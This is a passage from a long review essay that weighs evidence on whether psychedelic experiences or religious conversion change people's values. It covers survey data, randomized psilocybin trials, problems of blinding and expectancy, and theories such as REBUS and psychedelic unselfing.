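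Participants rated how important each of twelve areas of life was to them on a ten-point scale. Ten came from an existing questionnaire used in therapy research, and the researchers added environmental issues and art. One week after the drug, the average rating had risen by 1.04 points for spirituality, 0.80 for family, 0.68 for citizenship and community life, and 0.57 for intimate relationships. At four weeks, only family was still significantly higher, by 0.57. With 58 people left in the study, a rise of less than about half a point would probably not have been statistically significant, so the other three ratings may not have returned fully to their starting levels.

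None of the twelve values fell significantly, including work and recreation. In Miller and C'de Baca's interviews, by contrast, men's rankings of achievement, fame and power fell sharply. The format may partly explain the difference. Miller and C'de Baca's participants had to rank their values, so one could rise only if another dropped, whereas Calder and colleagues' participants rated each value separately and could raise spirituality without lowering anything else. Someone whose rating for spirituality goes from 5 to 6 while work stays at 9 would presumably still choose work when the two conflict.

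An average rise of one point could also come from a few large changes. If spirituality had risen by five points for 15 of the 74 people and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would have risen by 1.01. Readers can't tell from the published averages whether this happened or nearly everyone had a small rise.

For all twelve values, people who had given a low rating beforehand were more likely to give a higher one a week later. Some of this is regression to the mean. Suppose a woman would usually rate family at 7 but gives it 5 after an argument with her brother. Her next rating will probably be closer to 7 whether or not she takes a drug in between. In a large group, unusually low and unusually high answers should roughly cancel out, unless people tend to plan to take the drug when they feel cut off from others. Some probably do, so the group's ratings for family and relationships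 would have recovered somewhat even without the drug.

Spirituality rose by about two points more in people who took a classic psychedelic than in those who took MDMA. The MDMA users are the closest thing to a comparison group in any of the three surveys, because they also planned a drug experience and answered the same questions. The difference suggests that signing up and filling in forms does not fully explain the rise in spirituality, but the evidence is weak because only 14 people took MDMA and participants chose their own drug.

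| | Timmermann and colleagues | Nayak and colleagues | Calder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' plans | A psychedelic at a ceremony or guided session | Psilocybin, rarely at a ceremony | A psychedelic or MDMA |
| People who took part | 866 | 7,989 | 96 |
| People in the main tests | 122 | 623 for metaphysics, 657 for religious outlook, 255 for mind perception | 74 at one week, 58 at four |
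| Last follow-up | Six months | Two to three months | Four weeks |
| Higher at the last follow-up | Non-physicalist beliefs | Mind perception, determinism | Family |
| Rose, then fell back | Fatalism | None | Spirituality, intimate relationships, citizenship |
| No significant change | Materialism as a single statement | Materialism, idealism, dualism, religious outlook | The other eight values |
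| Comparison group who took no drug | None | None | None |

### Why the two belief surveys disagree

The results of the two belief surveys are more alike than their titles suggest. Timmermann and colleagues' participants agreed more after the ceremonies that mind is a quality of all things, and Nayak and colleagues' participants attributed consciousness to more of the things they were asked about. In both surveys, belief that events are fated or determined rose slightly. Both included nearly the same statement of materialism. Nayak and colleagues found no change in agreement with it, and Timmermann and colleagues do not list it among the individual statements that changed significantly.

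The two surveys do conflict over dualism, which rose after the ceremonies but not in the later survey. The wording may have contributed. Timmermann and colleagues' statement describes mind and matter as two separate realms of existence, whereas Nayak and colleagues' statement calls them completely distinct aspects of primary reality. Someone who feels they have just visited another realm has more reason to agree with the first statement. Several other statements in the ceremony survey were also about realms beyond the physical world, which Nayak and colleagues did not ask about.

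Combining many beliefs into one score also makes it harder to see what changed. In *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024) asked 701 people who had taken psychedelics about 42 metaphysical statements. The answers formed separate groups for idealism and materialism, rather than a single scale with materialism at one end. A combined score could therefore rise because someone came to agree more with idealism, even if their belief in materialism hadn't changed.

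The number of statements matters less. Combining nine answers reduces random variation, so the ceremony survey could have detected a shift that a single question would miss. But Nayak and colleagues had five times as many people in their tests, and a rough calculation suggests they would probably have detected a shift as large as the one after the ceremonies, at least by the last follow-up. The ceremony shift of about 0.23 at four weeks would be about 0.16 on a single statement, because of the extra random variation. Nayak and colleagues also had fewer first-timers (between 13% and 26%, depending on which of their figures one uses, compared with 43% in the ceremony tests), which lowers the expected change to between 0.10 and 0.13. The observed changes in materialism, idealism and dualism were between −0.06 and 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

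The remaining possible explanations are the ceremony and the kind of people who choose to attend one. Nayak and colleagues tested whether taking psilocybin at a ceremony made a difference and found that it did not, but only 2% to 4% of their participants had done so. That is at most about 26 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Timmermann and colleagues had no participants outside a guided setting for comparison. People who pay for a retreat may also be more open to a spiritual interpretation than people who take mushrooms at home, and neither survey can separate this from the influence of the ceremony.

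Both surveys lost most of their participants, with 86% of the ceremony sample and 92% of Nayak and colleagues' sample missing from the main results. The tests compare each remaining person with their own earlier answers, so dropout alone does not create a change, but it can make the measured change unrepresentative of the full sample. If the 744 people missing from the ceremony tests had not changed at all, the average shift across everyone would have been a seventh of the reported one.

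In *Turn on, Tune in, and Drop out*, Hübner, Haijen and colleagues (2021) used an earlier online survey of psychedelic users to examine who leaves this kind of study. Of 741 people, 71% had dropped out by the four-week follow-up. Those who left tended to be younger, more extraverted and less conscientious. Neither enthusiasm for psychedelics, a difficult trip, nor a change in wellbeing, depression or anxiety by the second week predicted dropout. Hübner and colleagues did not examine metaphysical beliefs. If younger people also dropped out of the ceremony survey more often, the reported shift may be too small, because the path model links youth to greater change.

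Dropout could explain the disagreement only if it biased the two surveys in different directions, for example if people with stable beliefs dropped out of one and people whose beliefs had changed dropped out of the other. Nothing in Hübner and colleagues' results suggests this. The surveys more likely disagree because the ceremony survey had more questions about other realms and a larger share of first-timers, and its participants were sharing an intense experience with a group.

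### Religious conversion, with comparison groups

None of the three drug surveys had a comparison group of similar people who took no drug. Their participants may have been changing already, or researchers' repeated questions about insects and family may have changed how they thought about them. A study of religious conversion did include a comparison group, and it is the best prospective evidence on whether values change with a conversion.

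*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, followed 455 non-Christian Chinese people recruited mostly through universities, churches and Facebook adverts in Hong Kong and Macau. Over about three years, 46 of them became Protestants. The researchers compared these converts with two groups of 92 people, one Christian throughout and the other non-Christian throughout, both matched to the converts by age, sex, education and household income. Everyone rated ten broad values at the start and again at the end.

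Benevolence, or caring about the welfare of people close to you, rose among the converts and fell in both comparison groups. Tradition also rose among the converts, and achievement fell more steeply than in the other groups. Conformity fell, although Hui and colleagues had predicted a rise. They speculate that joining a minority religion in a secular society requires a willingness to go against the norm. Power became more important to the non-Christians, while its importance to the converts hardly changed.

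The comparison groups mattered even more for mood, because depressive mood fell in all three groups and the decline was not significantly steeper among the converts. Without those groups, a researcher might have credited Christianity for the converts' improvement. Stress and anxiety, however, did fall more among the converts than among the others.

The differences in how the groups' values changed were small, accounting for roughly 4% to 6% of the variation on the values concerned. Some of the measures were also unreliable, including the one for tradition. Because the two measurements were about three years apart, the results do not show that anyone's values changed suddenly. A convert might have become more benevolent in the year before joining a church, or gradually in the two years after. Hui and colleagues counted people as converts when they began to describe themselves as Christian,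 whether or not they had had a dramatic experience.

Values at the start did not predict who would convert, though with only 46 converts a modest difference could have gone undetected. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018), which followed Christians for three years, did find an earlier difference in those who left the faith. They already tended to put less value on conformity, tradition and benevolence before leaving, according to a summary of the study by the psychology writer Christian Jarrett.

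Two other prospective studies come closer to studying a single intense experience, but they did not track people's priorities. *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents* (Schnitker, Felke and colleagues, 2014) assessed teenagers before a religious summer camp and again a year later. Those who reported a spiritual transformation later improved in traits such as patience and gratitude. *Predictors and outcomes of experiences deemed religious* (Hui, Lau and colleagues, 2015) surveyed churchgoers three times. Feeling unusual joy and peace in prayer predicted a sense of a closer relationship with God, more religious practice and better sleep. Speaking in tongues predicted no change in any of the measures, and being healed of a serious illness sometimes had negative consequences.

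There appears to be no prospective study of values before and after an unplanned epiphany of the kind Miller and C'de Baca collected. Such a study would have to be very large. About one in ten of the non-Christians in Hui and colleagues' study converted to Christianity in three years. If one person in a hundred had a quantum change in the same period, researchers would need to follow 4,600 people to get 46 cases.

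## Randomized trials of psilocybin

Researchers have run randomized trials of psilocybin with depressed patients, healthy volunteers and members of the clergy. In each, people who took a psychedelic dose reported more change than the comparison group. It is harder to say whether their values changed, partly because of the questions the researchers asked and partly because almost everyone can tell whether they have taken psilocybin.

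### Beliefs in a depression trial

Timmermann and colleagues included some statements from their ceremony survey in a double-blind trial for major depression. Thirty patients had two sessions with 25 mg of psilocybin and took a daily placebo for six weeks. Another 29 took escitalopram, a common antidepressant, every day and had two sessions with 1 mg of psilocybin as a control dose. Since both groups had psilocybin sessions, attending a session can't by itself explain a difference between them.

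The patients responded to five of the survey's statements before treatment and again six weeks after it began. Non-physicalist beliefs rose by d = 0.45 in the psilocybin group and by d = 0.2 in the escitalopram group, a rise that was not statistically significant.

Nayak and colleagues object that nobody reported a direct comparison between the psilocybin and escitalopram groups. This would be a serious omission, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ. With about 30 patients in each group, the true effect could plausibly range from 0.1 to 0.8 for psilocybin and from −0.2 to 0.6 for escitalopram, and those ranges mostly overlap.

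But Timmermann and colleagues did report a comparison. After adjusting for where each patient started, they found that beliefs changed more over time in one group than in the other (F = 3.13, p = 0.041). Nayak and colleagues are therefore wrong about the omission, though they are right to be cautious about the result. The p-value is one-tailed, meaning it counts only differences in the predicted direction. Timmermann and colleagues justify this by saying the ceremony survey had given them a clear prediction. A two-tailed test of the same data gives p = 0.082, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

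Recovery from depression might itself change how people see the world. If that were the whole explanation, patients who recovered on escitalopram should have shifted as much as those who recovered on psilocybin. Among patients whose depression scores fell by at least half, the shift was 0.56 standard deviations larger with psilocybin, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 1.26, so the trial can't rule out equal shifts.

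The shortened questionnaire also left out the statement that mind is a quality of all things, so the trial cannot confirm the rise in panpsychism that Timmermann and colleagues found after ceremonies. They acknowledge that the trial's staff may have held non-physicalist views and passed them on to patients.

### Perceived change in healthy volunteers

Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed a trial that also measured participants' values. COMPASS Pathways funded the trial, which tested the company's psilocybin at King's College London. Of 89 healthy volunteers, 30 took a single dose of 10 mg, 30 took 25 mg and 29 took starch capsules.

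The volunteers filled in the Life Changes Inventory 8 and 85 days after the dose. On this questionnaire, originally for people who have had near-death experiences, respondents rate how much each of 50 items has changed since the experience, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). At day 85 the average was 0.49 in the 10 mg group, 0.47 in the 25 mg group and 0.10 in the placebo group. Someone who rated half the items +1 and the rest 0 would score 0.50.

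The table shows the difference from placebo at day 85 in each area. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Area | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Appreciation for life | +0.63* | +0.52* |
| Self-acceptance | +0.51* | +0.52* |
| Concern for others | +0.38* | +0.51* |
| Spirituality | +0.40* | +0.37* |
| Quest for meaning | +0.39* | +0.35* |
| Appreciation for death | +0.18 | +0.22 |
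| Social and planetary values | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Religiousness | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Worldly achievement | −0.25* | −0.10 |

Spirituality rose and worldly achievement fell, as they did among the men Miller and C'de Baca interviewed, although the fall in achievement was small and clear only at the lower dose. The largest differences were in appreciation for life and self-acceptance, which describe how people feel about their lives and themselves more than what they prioritize.

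The higher dose had no greater effect than the lower dose of 10 mg. The lower dose may be enough to produce the full effect, since Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues note that it has pronounced subjective effects. But volunteers in both groups probably knew they had taken psilocybin, and the same pattern would appear if knowing this led them to report change.

The researchers never measured these volunteers' values. Even without a baseline, they could have asked everyone at day 85 what mattered most to them. Because the groups were assigned at random, a clear difference in their answers would have been evidence that psilocybin had changed people's values. Instead, they asked people how much they had changed. The trial therefore shows that psilocybin leads people to say their values have changed. The retrospective surveys could not show that, but it is still a finding about perceived change. The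 placebo group also had to report changes since a "psilocybin experience" that most of them presumably realized they had not had.

Questionnaires that the same volunteers filled in both before and after the dose showed no comparable changes. The psilocybin and placebo groups did not differ in any of five personality traits or in psychiatric symptoms at either follow-up. An earlier analysis of the trial had found no difference in empathy or social responsibility, even though the psilocybin groups said they had become more concerned for others. Someone can decide to put other people first without scoring higher on an empathy questionnaire, and a trial of 89 people could miss a modest change. Even so, Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch casts doubt on whether the Life Changes Inventory measures change at all.

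*Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* (Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger difference from an earlier placebo-controlled study at a meditation retreat, which used a revised version of the same questionnaire. Four months afterwards, the psilocybin group averaged 0.75 and the placebo group 0.19. The retreat may have strengthened the drug's effect, but it may also have given people more reason to think they should have changed. The researchers again asked only about perceived change.

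### Oceanic boundlessness

The King's College volunteers rated their experience five to six hours after taking the capsules. One scale measured oceanic boundlessness, a pleasant sense of unreality and detachment from oneself, with euphoria, feelings of unity and spiritual experiences. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues wanted to know whether psilocybin led people to report changed values by producing this feeling.

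They used a mediation analysis, which multiplies two estimates. The first is how much the drug raised oceanic boundlessness compared with placebo. The second is how much more change people reported for each extra point of boundlessness, comparing only people who had taken the same dose. For example, if psilocybin raised boundlessness by 40 points and each point went with 0.005 more perceived change, the indirect effect, which is the part that runs through boundlessness, would be 40 × 0.005 = 0.2. The direct effect is the rest of the drug's total effect.

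At day 85, the indirect effect through boundlessness was 0.20 for the 10 mg dose and 0.24 for the 25 mg dose, and the direct effects were 0.31 and 0.23. Boundlessness therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the difference from placebo in the 10 mg group and about half in the 25 mg group.

This does not prove that feeling boundless made people change, or even that it made them say they had. The first of the two estimates is causal because volunteers were randomly assigned to take psilocybin, but how boundless they felt afterwards was not randomized. Volunteers who hope for a revelation may be more likely both to feel at one with everything and to say three months later that their values have changed, even if the feeling contributed nothing. People who tend to give strong answers on questionnaires would produce the same link. The volunteers rated their boundlessness before they reported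 any change, which slightly strengthens the case for causation but does not rule out these explanations. To test properly whether the feeling causes change, researchers would have to vary the experience while keeping the dose the same.

The link also weakened with time. Among people who took psilocybin, the correlation between boundlessness and overall perceived change fell from 0.51 at day 8 to 0.31 at day 85. Still, the link is unlikely to be due to chance. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues calculated 160 correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so they could expect about eight to reach significance by chance. They found 31 significant correlations, 15 of which involved oceanic boundlessness. Hearing sounds differently during the session also appeared to explain a rise in social and planetary values, but only at day 8, and with this many tests that result could easily be due to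 chance.

### Unblinding, expectancy and active placebos

A double-blind trial is supposed to stop participants and researchers from knowing who got the drug. Functional unblinding happens when the drug's effects reveal who got it. The groups can then differ in expectancy, the influence of people's expectations on what they feel and report. Expectancy can also affect the placebo group, where a volunteer who felt nothing may conclude that he missed out on the drug.

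One remedy is an active placebo, a comparison substance with some noticeable effect of its own. EPISODE, a German trial, enrolled 144 depressed patients who had tried at least two antidepressants without enough benefit. It compared 25 mg of psilocybin with 5 mg, which has only mild effects, and with 100 mg of nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3. All patients also had psychotherapeutic sessions. Mertens, Koslowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficacy and safety of psilocybin in treatment-resistant major depression* that after six weeks, depression scores had fallen by at least half in 17.0% of patients given 25 mg, 12.5% of those given 5 mg and 10.6% of those given nicotinamide. The difference between the high dose and nicotinamide was not significant (p = 0.19).

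The active placebo did little to disguise the drug. In the high-dose group, 86% correctly guessed what they had taken, according to The Mental Elf's *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for difficult-to-treat depression*, an appraisal by the researcher Matt Butler. It also reports that after one week, 16 of the 47 high-dose patients met the same standard of improvement, compared with 3 of the 47 on nicotinamide. By week six, eight high-dose patients and five on nicotinamide met it.

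Average depression scores did fall further with the high dose, by 6.1 points compared with 3.1 on nicotinamide. Mertens and colleagues consider this exploratory evidence of a meaningful benefit, though they call the trial inconclusive overall. James Hudson and Harrison Pope, psychiatrists who wrote an accompanying editorial, think expectation alone could plausibly explain the difference. According to Psychiatric Times' *Investigating the Effect of Psilocybin in Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026), they add that patients may even feel responsible for getting better. Nobody can check the role of expectation in EPISODE because the researchers did not measure what patients expected.

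EPISODE also suggests that the effect of expectancy is limited. Most high-dose patients knew what they had taken, but this knowledge and the drug together had not produced a significant difference in response rates by week six. A self-report of changed values is probably easier to influence than a depression score, which a trained interviewer assigns after asking about specific symptoms. The interviewer may not be fully blind either, but the participant alone determines a score on the Life Changes Inventory.

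A Swedish trial did measure expectations, but its active placebo was even worse at concealing which drug patients had received. In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026) gave 35 patients either 25 mg of psilocybin or 100 mg of niacin, another form of vitamin B3, which can make the skin flush. None of the patients had taken a psychedelic before, so they could not recognize the effects from experience. A year later, 16 of 17 people in the psilocybin group and all 16 who answered in the niacin group correctly guessed which drug they had received, with average confidence of at least 9 out of 10. At day 8, the interviewers, who were supposed to be blinded, had also guessed correctly for 27 of 34 patients.

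Before the session, both groups expected about the same benefit, 57 on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomization should produce this balance, but it does not rule out expectancy effects, because participants formed those expectations before they knew what they would get. Once the drug took effect, or failed to, the two groups had very different reasons to expect improvement, and nobody measured their expectations again.

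Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think it very likely that their volunteers worked out what they had taken. They suspect that people who had used psilocybin before (37% of the sample) were especially likely to report the changes they believed it caused, but among those who took psilocybin in the trial, previous use had almost no correlation with overall perceived change. This does not rule out an effect of expectations, because people who have never tried the drug may also have heard what it is supposed to do.

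### The trial with clergy

*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Johns Hopkins and New York University with 29 clergy who had never taken a psychedelic. Clergy know their own traditions well and can describe a shift in detail, though most have little room to become more religious. The researchers randomly assigned 13 to have two psilocybin sessions about a month apart and 16 to wait. The first dose was 20 mg per 70 kg of body weight, and the second was 20 or 30 mg.

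Six months after screening, the clergy who had taken psilocybin reported significantly greater positive changes than those still waiting. The changes were in their religious practices, attitudes about their religion and effectiveness as religious leaders, and in their non-religious attitudes, moods and behaviour. The waiting group later had sessions too. Sixteen months after the second session, 96% of the 24 people who had completed both ranked at least one among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 79% strongly endorsed positive effects on their religious practices, such as prayer. According to the full abstract, in Neuroscience News' *Psilocybin Elevates Spiritual Awareness*, 71% reported a greater appreciation of other religions, and 46% ranked a session among the five most psychologically challenging experiences of their lives.

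Participants in the waiting group knew they had not yet taken psilocybin, so this design controls for expectancy even less than a starch capsule would. The recruitment probably raised expectations further. The journalist Michael Pollan reports in *This is Your Priest on Drugs* that one advertisement read "Seeking Clergy to Take Part in a Research Study of Psilocybin and Sacred Experience". The questionnaires that participants filled in months later also referred to their "sacred experience". Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told Pollan that if you tell people they will have a sacred experience, some of them will. Rick Strassman, a psychiatrist who studied psychedelics in the 1990s, thought that volunteers would tend to be people already hungry for a mystical experience.

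The session room reinforced the message. It contained a small statue of the Buddha, and one participant, the Episcopal minister Hunt Priest, received his capsule in a chalice-shaped incense burner. He remembered one of his guides conveying that he was about to meet God. Pollan is not hostile to this research, and he donated to a professorship that Griffiths regarded as part of his own legacy.

An audit by the Johns Hopkins ethics board found that two unapproved team members had worked directly on the trial, and that one of them was also a funder. Another funder led the analysis of the interviews, and the board did not know that this person was funding the study. Griffiths and colleagues disclose these findings in the paper. Matthew Johnson, a co-author, accused Griffiths of acting as a spiritual leader and biasing the outcome, according to Religion News Service's *After a decade of controversy,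 clergy psychedelic study is published*. The sample was 97% white, 76% Christian and 69% male.

Five of the 29 did not return for a second session, and the later percentages exclude them. One was Rita Powell, now the Episcopal chaplain at Harvard, who declined because she had encountered what she called "the abyss" in her first session. If none of the five would have ranked a session among their most spiritually significant experiences, the 96% would fall to 79% (23 of 29). If none would have endorsed positive effects on their religious practices, the share endorsing those effects would fall from 79% to 66%.

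Participants changed in different directions. One rabbi told the researchers that all religions contain all the truths, while a Presbyterian minister became less tolerant of institutional religion. Others told Religion News Service that they felt more grounded in their own tradition, or had become convinced that no spiritual experience happens apart from the brain. An average score for "positive change" would hide these differences, because someone who now prays more and someone who has lost patience with their church could both contribute to it.

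The rabbi Zac Kamenetz, the Muslim leader Sughra Ahmed and Priest each founded an organization for members of their own faith who are interested in psychedelics. This is better evidence of changed priorities than questionnaire answers, because starting an organization takes time that could go to something else. But three cases that drew journalists' attention cannot show how common such changes were. Another participant, the Methodist pastor Dave Barnhart, warned that profound spiritual experiences do not automatically make people more ethical.

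### A trial that would settle the matter

A better trial would have participants rank a list of values before the dose, a week later and several more times over a year, without seeing their earlier answers. They would rank the values, as Miller and C'de Baca's interviewees did, rather than rate each one separately. Adjusting for the first ranking would make the trial more sensitive. Researchers need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If rankings before and after the dose correlate at 0.7, the adjustment cuts this to about 90 per group.

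The comparison group would need an active placebo that people could mistake for psilocybin, which nicotinamide and niacin are not. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suggest another psychoactive drug that is not a psychedelic, or a dose of psilocybin well below 10 mg. In EPISODE, 5 mg was no better than nicotinamide at producing a significant contrast, though the trial does not show how often people mistook it for a larger dose. A stronger comparison drug would be more convincing, but it might also change values, which would make the trial underestimate psilocybin's effect. With any placebo, researchers should ask participants to guess their group on the day of the session, and ask what they expect before and after the dose.

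Researchers cannot simply hide from participants that the trial is about values. Timmermann and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues both argue that people should know before they consent that their beliefs might change, and the same argument applies to values. But telling participants this leads them to expect a change, and the trial needs to control for that expectation. Researchers can at least give every group the same warning and avoid saying which values might become more or less important.

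The trial would also have to record behaviour. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues cite interviews in which almost half of the patients who had taken psilocybin for depression reported major changes in habits such as diet, smoking or drinking. Researchers could test for nicotine and record working hours, donations and time spent with family before and after the dose. They could also ask relatives who do not know which drug the person took. If someone now ranks family above career but works the same hours, they may sincerely hold the new ranking but not yet act on it.

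This requires a comparison group that goes without psilocybin for long enough. In EPISODE, everyone had received a high dose by week six, which was fair to the patients but meant there was no clean comparison after that. Yngwe and colleagues kept their niacin group as a comparison for a year, though two people in it took psychedelics on their own during that time. Of the 35 participants, 33 completed the last questionnaire.

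## Explanations of how one episode could reorganize values

Even a trial showing that psilocybin changes people's priorities would not explain how. An explanation has to account for why priorities that held for years changed in a day, and why they moved towards family or faith, for example, rather than money. Researchers have offered four main explanations, most of which explain the sudden loss of stability better than the direction of the change. Other researchers think the direction comes from suggestion or mood.

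### Loosened beliefs

The best-known theory is REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), which Carhart-Harris and Friston proposed in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019). It builds on predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and uses its errors to correct its expectations. Each expectation has a precision, the inverse of its variance, which corresponds roughly to how confident the person feels. The broadest expectations sit at the top of a hierarchy and include people's beliefs about what kind of person they are.

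A confident belief barely moves when evidence arrives against it. Suppose a belief sits at 0 with a precision of 4, and new evidence points to 1 with a precision of 1. The updated belief is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

(4 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.2

If a drug cuts the precision of the old belief to 1, the same evidence moves it further:

(1 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

At the original precision, the person would need four equally strong pieces of evidence to reach 0.5. In this way, one episode could have the effect of several ordinary experiences.

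Psychedelics stimulate the serotonin 2A receptor, which is especially common in brain regions near the top of the hierarchy. Carhart-Harris and Friston think this makes the cells that carry expectations more sensitive to errors from lower levels. They compare the process to annealing, in which a metalworker heats metal so that its structure can shift and then lets it cool. As the drug wears off, the person regains confidence, possibly in a different belief.

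Most of the behavioural evidence concerns perception. People on LSD show a weaker brain response to an odd tone in a series of identical ones, as if they had not fully learned to expect the usual tone. People on psilocybin are less likely to fill in the missing edges of an illusory triangle. Carhart-Harris and Friston acknowledge that such findings do not directly concern high-level beliefs, and the review *Uncovering Psychedelics* describes the support for REBUS as preliminary and mainly from brain imaging. More relevant evidence comes from depressed patients, who became less pessimistic and more accurate in predicting events in their own lives after psilocybin treatment. But this does not show that they lost confidence in their old beliefs before they formed new ones.

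Safron and colleagues think psychedelics can also strengthen beliefs. They call their complementary model SEBUS, for "strengthened beliefs under psychedelics", and include a more intense awareness of one's priorities in life among its possible effects. One way to represent this in the same sum is to leave the old belief at a precision of 4 and raise the precision of the evidence to 4, because the experience feels so compelling. The result is again 0.5, but the person is more confident in it, because the precisions add up to 8 instead of the 2 they add up to when the old belief loosens. Many of Miller and C'de Baca's interviewees came away certain of an important truth, which seems to fit the higher total better. However, Carhart-Harris and Friston had already written that they knew of no evidence that psychedelics make people give too much weight to incoming signals.

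REBUS is also a theory about beliefs, so it needs an extra step to explain a change in values. A man who puts his career first because he expects promotion to make him happy could revise that expectation, and his priorities might change as a result. If he values achievement for its own sake, it is much less clear what would count as evidence against that value.

The theory also does not explain or predict the direction of change. If the evidence had pointed to −1, the same loosening would have moved the belief to −0.5. Carhart-Harris and Friston do describe where a new direction might come from. They say that the evidence includes feelings and memories that the old belief had suppressed, and that intention, care and setting help guide the revision.

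The idea that psilocybin only loosens beliefs, without pushing them in a particular direction, is therefore compatible with Nayak and colleagues' finding that average agreement with materialism hardly changed after the drug. Some people might have become more materialist and others less so. To test this, researchers would have to check whether individuals' answers change more after psilocybin than between two surveys with no drug in between.

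### Stress and the pivotal mental state

In *Pivotal mental states*, Brouwer and Carhart-Harris (2020) try to explain sudden transformation both with and without drugs. They propose that psychedelics exploit a system that evolved to help people learn quickly and deeply in a crisis. Chronic stress prepares the system by increasing the number or sensitivity of serotonin 2A receptors. An acute shock then releases serotonin, which acts on those receptors and produces a pivotal mental state, a short, intense period in which the brain changes easily and the person rapidly forms new associations. The outcome depends on context, which they take to include a person's genes and childhood as well as where the episode happens.

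The state can end in a spiritual breakthrough or in psychosis. Both often follow a period of dissatisfaction with life and can involve an altered sense of self, magical thinking and strange perceptions. Brouwer and Carhart-Harris argue that people overlook the connection because they classify these experiences by how they turn out. Their theory covers harmful changes, which the definition of quantum change excludes. It may also explain why so many religious traditions use fasting, isolation and sleeplessness to bring on visions. Ascetics choose these stressors and feel in control of them, which may protect against the persecutory thinking common in psychosis.

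Much of the biological evidence comes from animals, and it is mixed. Repeated defeat by other animals sensitizes the receptor system while a single defeat does not, as the theory requires. But studies of animals housed alone have found fewer receptors after four weeks and more after six and twelve, while another found lower activity of the receptor's gene at six weeks. Some studies also find fewer of these receptors in people with anorexia, although starvation is one of the stressors that should increase them. Brouwer and Carhart-Harris suggest that the receptors may have declined after long overuse. That may be true, but if stress can either raise or lower the number of receptors, researchers can't test the theory by counting them unless they predict the direction beforehand.

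In Miller and C'de Baca's questionnaire, participants recalled a bad year, which fits the idea that chronic stress prepares people for change. But nearly half were doing routine, everyday things when the experience came, so they had no obvious acute shock.

Context is a more serious weakness, because if it includes everything from genes to the weather, someone can always find a reason why one person had a breakthrough and another became psychotic. Brouwer and Carhart-Harris also discuss a narrower influence, the emotional tone of the episode. They cite a finding that the duration of bad feelings during a psychedelic experience predicts lasting harm, but their intensity does not. They acknowledge that manic psychosis can be euphoric, so pleasant feelings do not guarantee a good outcome.

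### Less attention to the self

*Psychedelic unselfing* (Kähönen, 2023) predicts the direction in which values change. The term "unselfing" comes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that anxious self-concern partly hides the world from people. In Kähönen's account, the psychedelic experience makes people attend less to their own worries and ambitions. They then notice the worth of other things, such as a forest, a piece of music or a stranger's trouble. In the months that follow, they may aspire to live by what they noticed and slowly adopt it as a motive. Kähönen opens with a young man who told Albert Hofmann, the chemist who first made LSD, that he had been "100 percent a businessman" before taking it. Afterwards he cared about art, literature and philosophy.

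Kähönen describes the direction of change using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, and opposite ones conflict. Power and achievement, which serve the self, lie opposite benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of other people and of nature. Unselfing should move people away from power and achievement and towards benevolence and universalism.

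Several findings fit this explanation. One prospective online survey in Kähönen's review found that people still felt closer to nature two years after a psychedelic experience, and that awe and loss of the sense of self statistically accounted for the change. Miller and C'de Baca's male participants ranked achievement, fame and power much lower than before. The Hong Kong and Macau converts, who had not been given a drug, also valued achievement less. In the King's College trial, oceanic boundlessness statistically accounted for part of the reported change.

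Other findings fit less well. The women Miller and C'de Baca interviewed put less weight on family and on faithfulness to others after the experience. Calder and colleagues found no fall in the importance of work. In the King's College trial, one of the largest differences from placebo was in self-acceptance. That is an attitude towards oneself, although someone who has stopped criticizing themselves may also think about themselves less. Kähönen's evidence that psychedelic users care less about financial success comes from a survey of lifetime use, and people who never cared much about money may be more likely to take psychedelics.

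Losing the sense of self can also be horrible. Brouwer and Carhart-Harris note that people with severe psychosis often experience it as invasive and torturous, and many of the people Argyri and colleagues interviewed about ontological shock temporarily felt that they or the world were not real. Kähönen acknowledges that the change towards self-transcendent values follows only some psychedelic experiences and that setting matters. Unselfing therefore better explains the direction of change when the experience goes well than why it sometimes goes badly.

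Whether a value change lasts may depend on what happens after the episode. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch, 2024) uses Bardi and Goodwin's model, in which values change by an automatic route, where something in the environment activates a value without the person deliberating, or an effortful one, where the person consciously reconsiders what matters. On either route, a single prompt usually has a temporary effect, and the change lasts only if the person keeps meeting the prompt or keeps reconsidering. Bardi and Goodwin make an exception for events so momentous that people examine their values deeply.

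However, the effects of major events on values often fade. Hannes and colleagues cite research in which values returned to their earlier levels between eleven days and five months after events such as the attack on the World Trade Center. Their own four surveys of German students, with 1,328 participants, found that most of the shifts during the second lockdown had reversed a year later, though freedom and independence remained more important. They surveyed different students each time, so the results describe the student population, not individuals. Still, fading is common enough that a theory of sudden value change should explain what keeps the new values in place. For a convert, it could be a congregation that meets every week, while a person who takes mushrooms alone and goes back to the same job may have nothing similar.

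### Values that did not fit together

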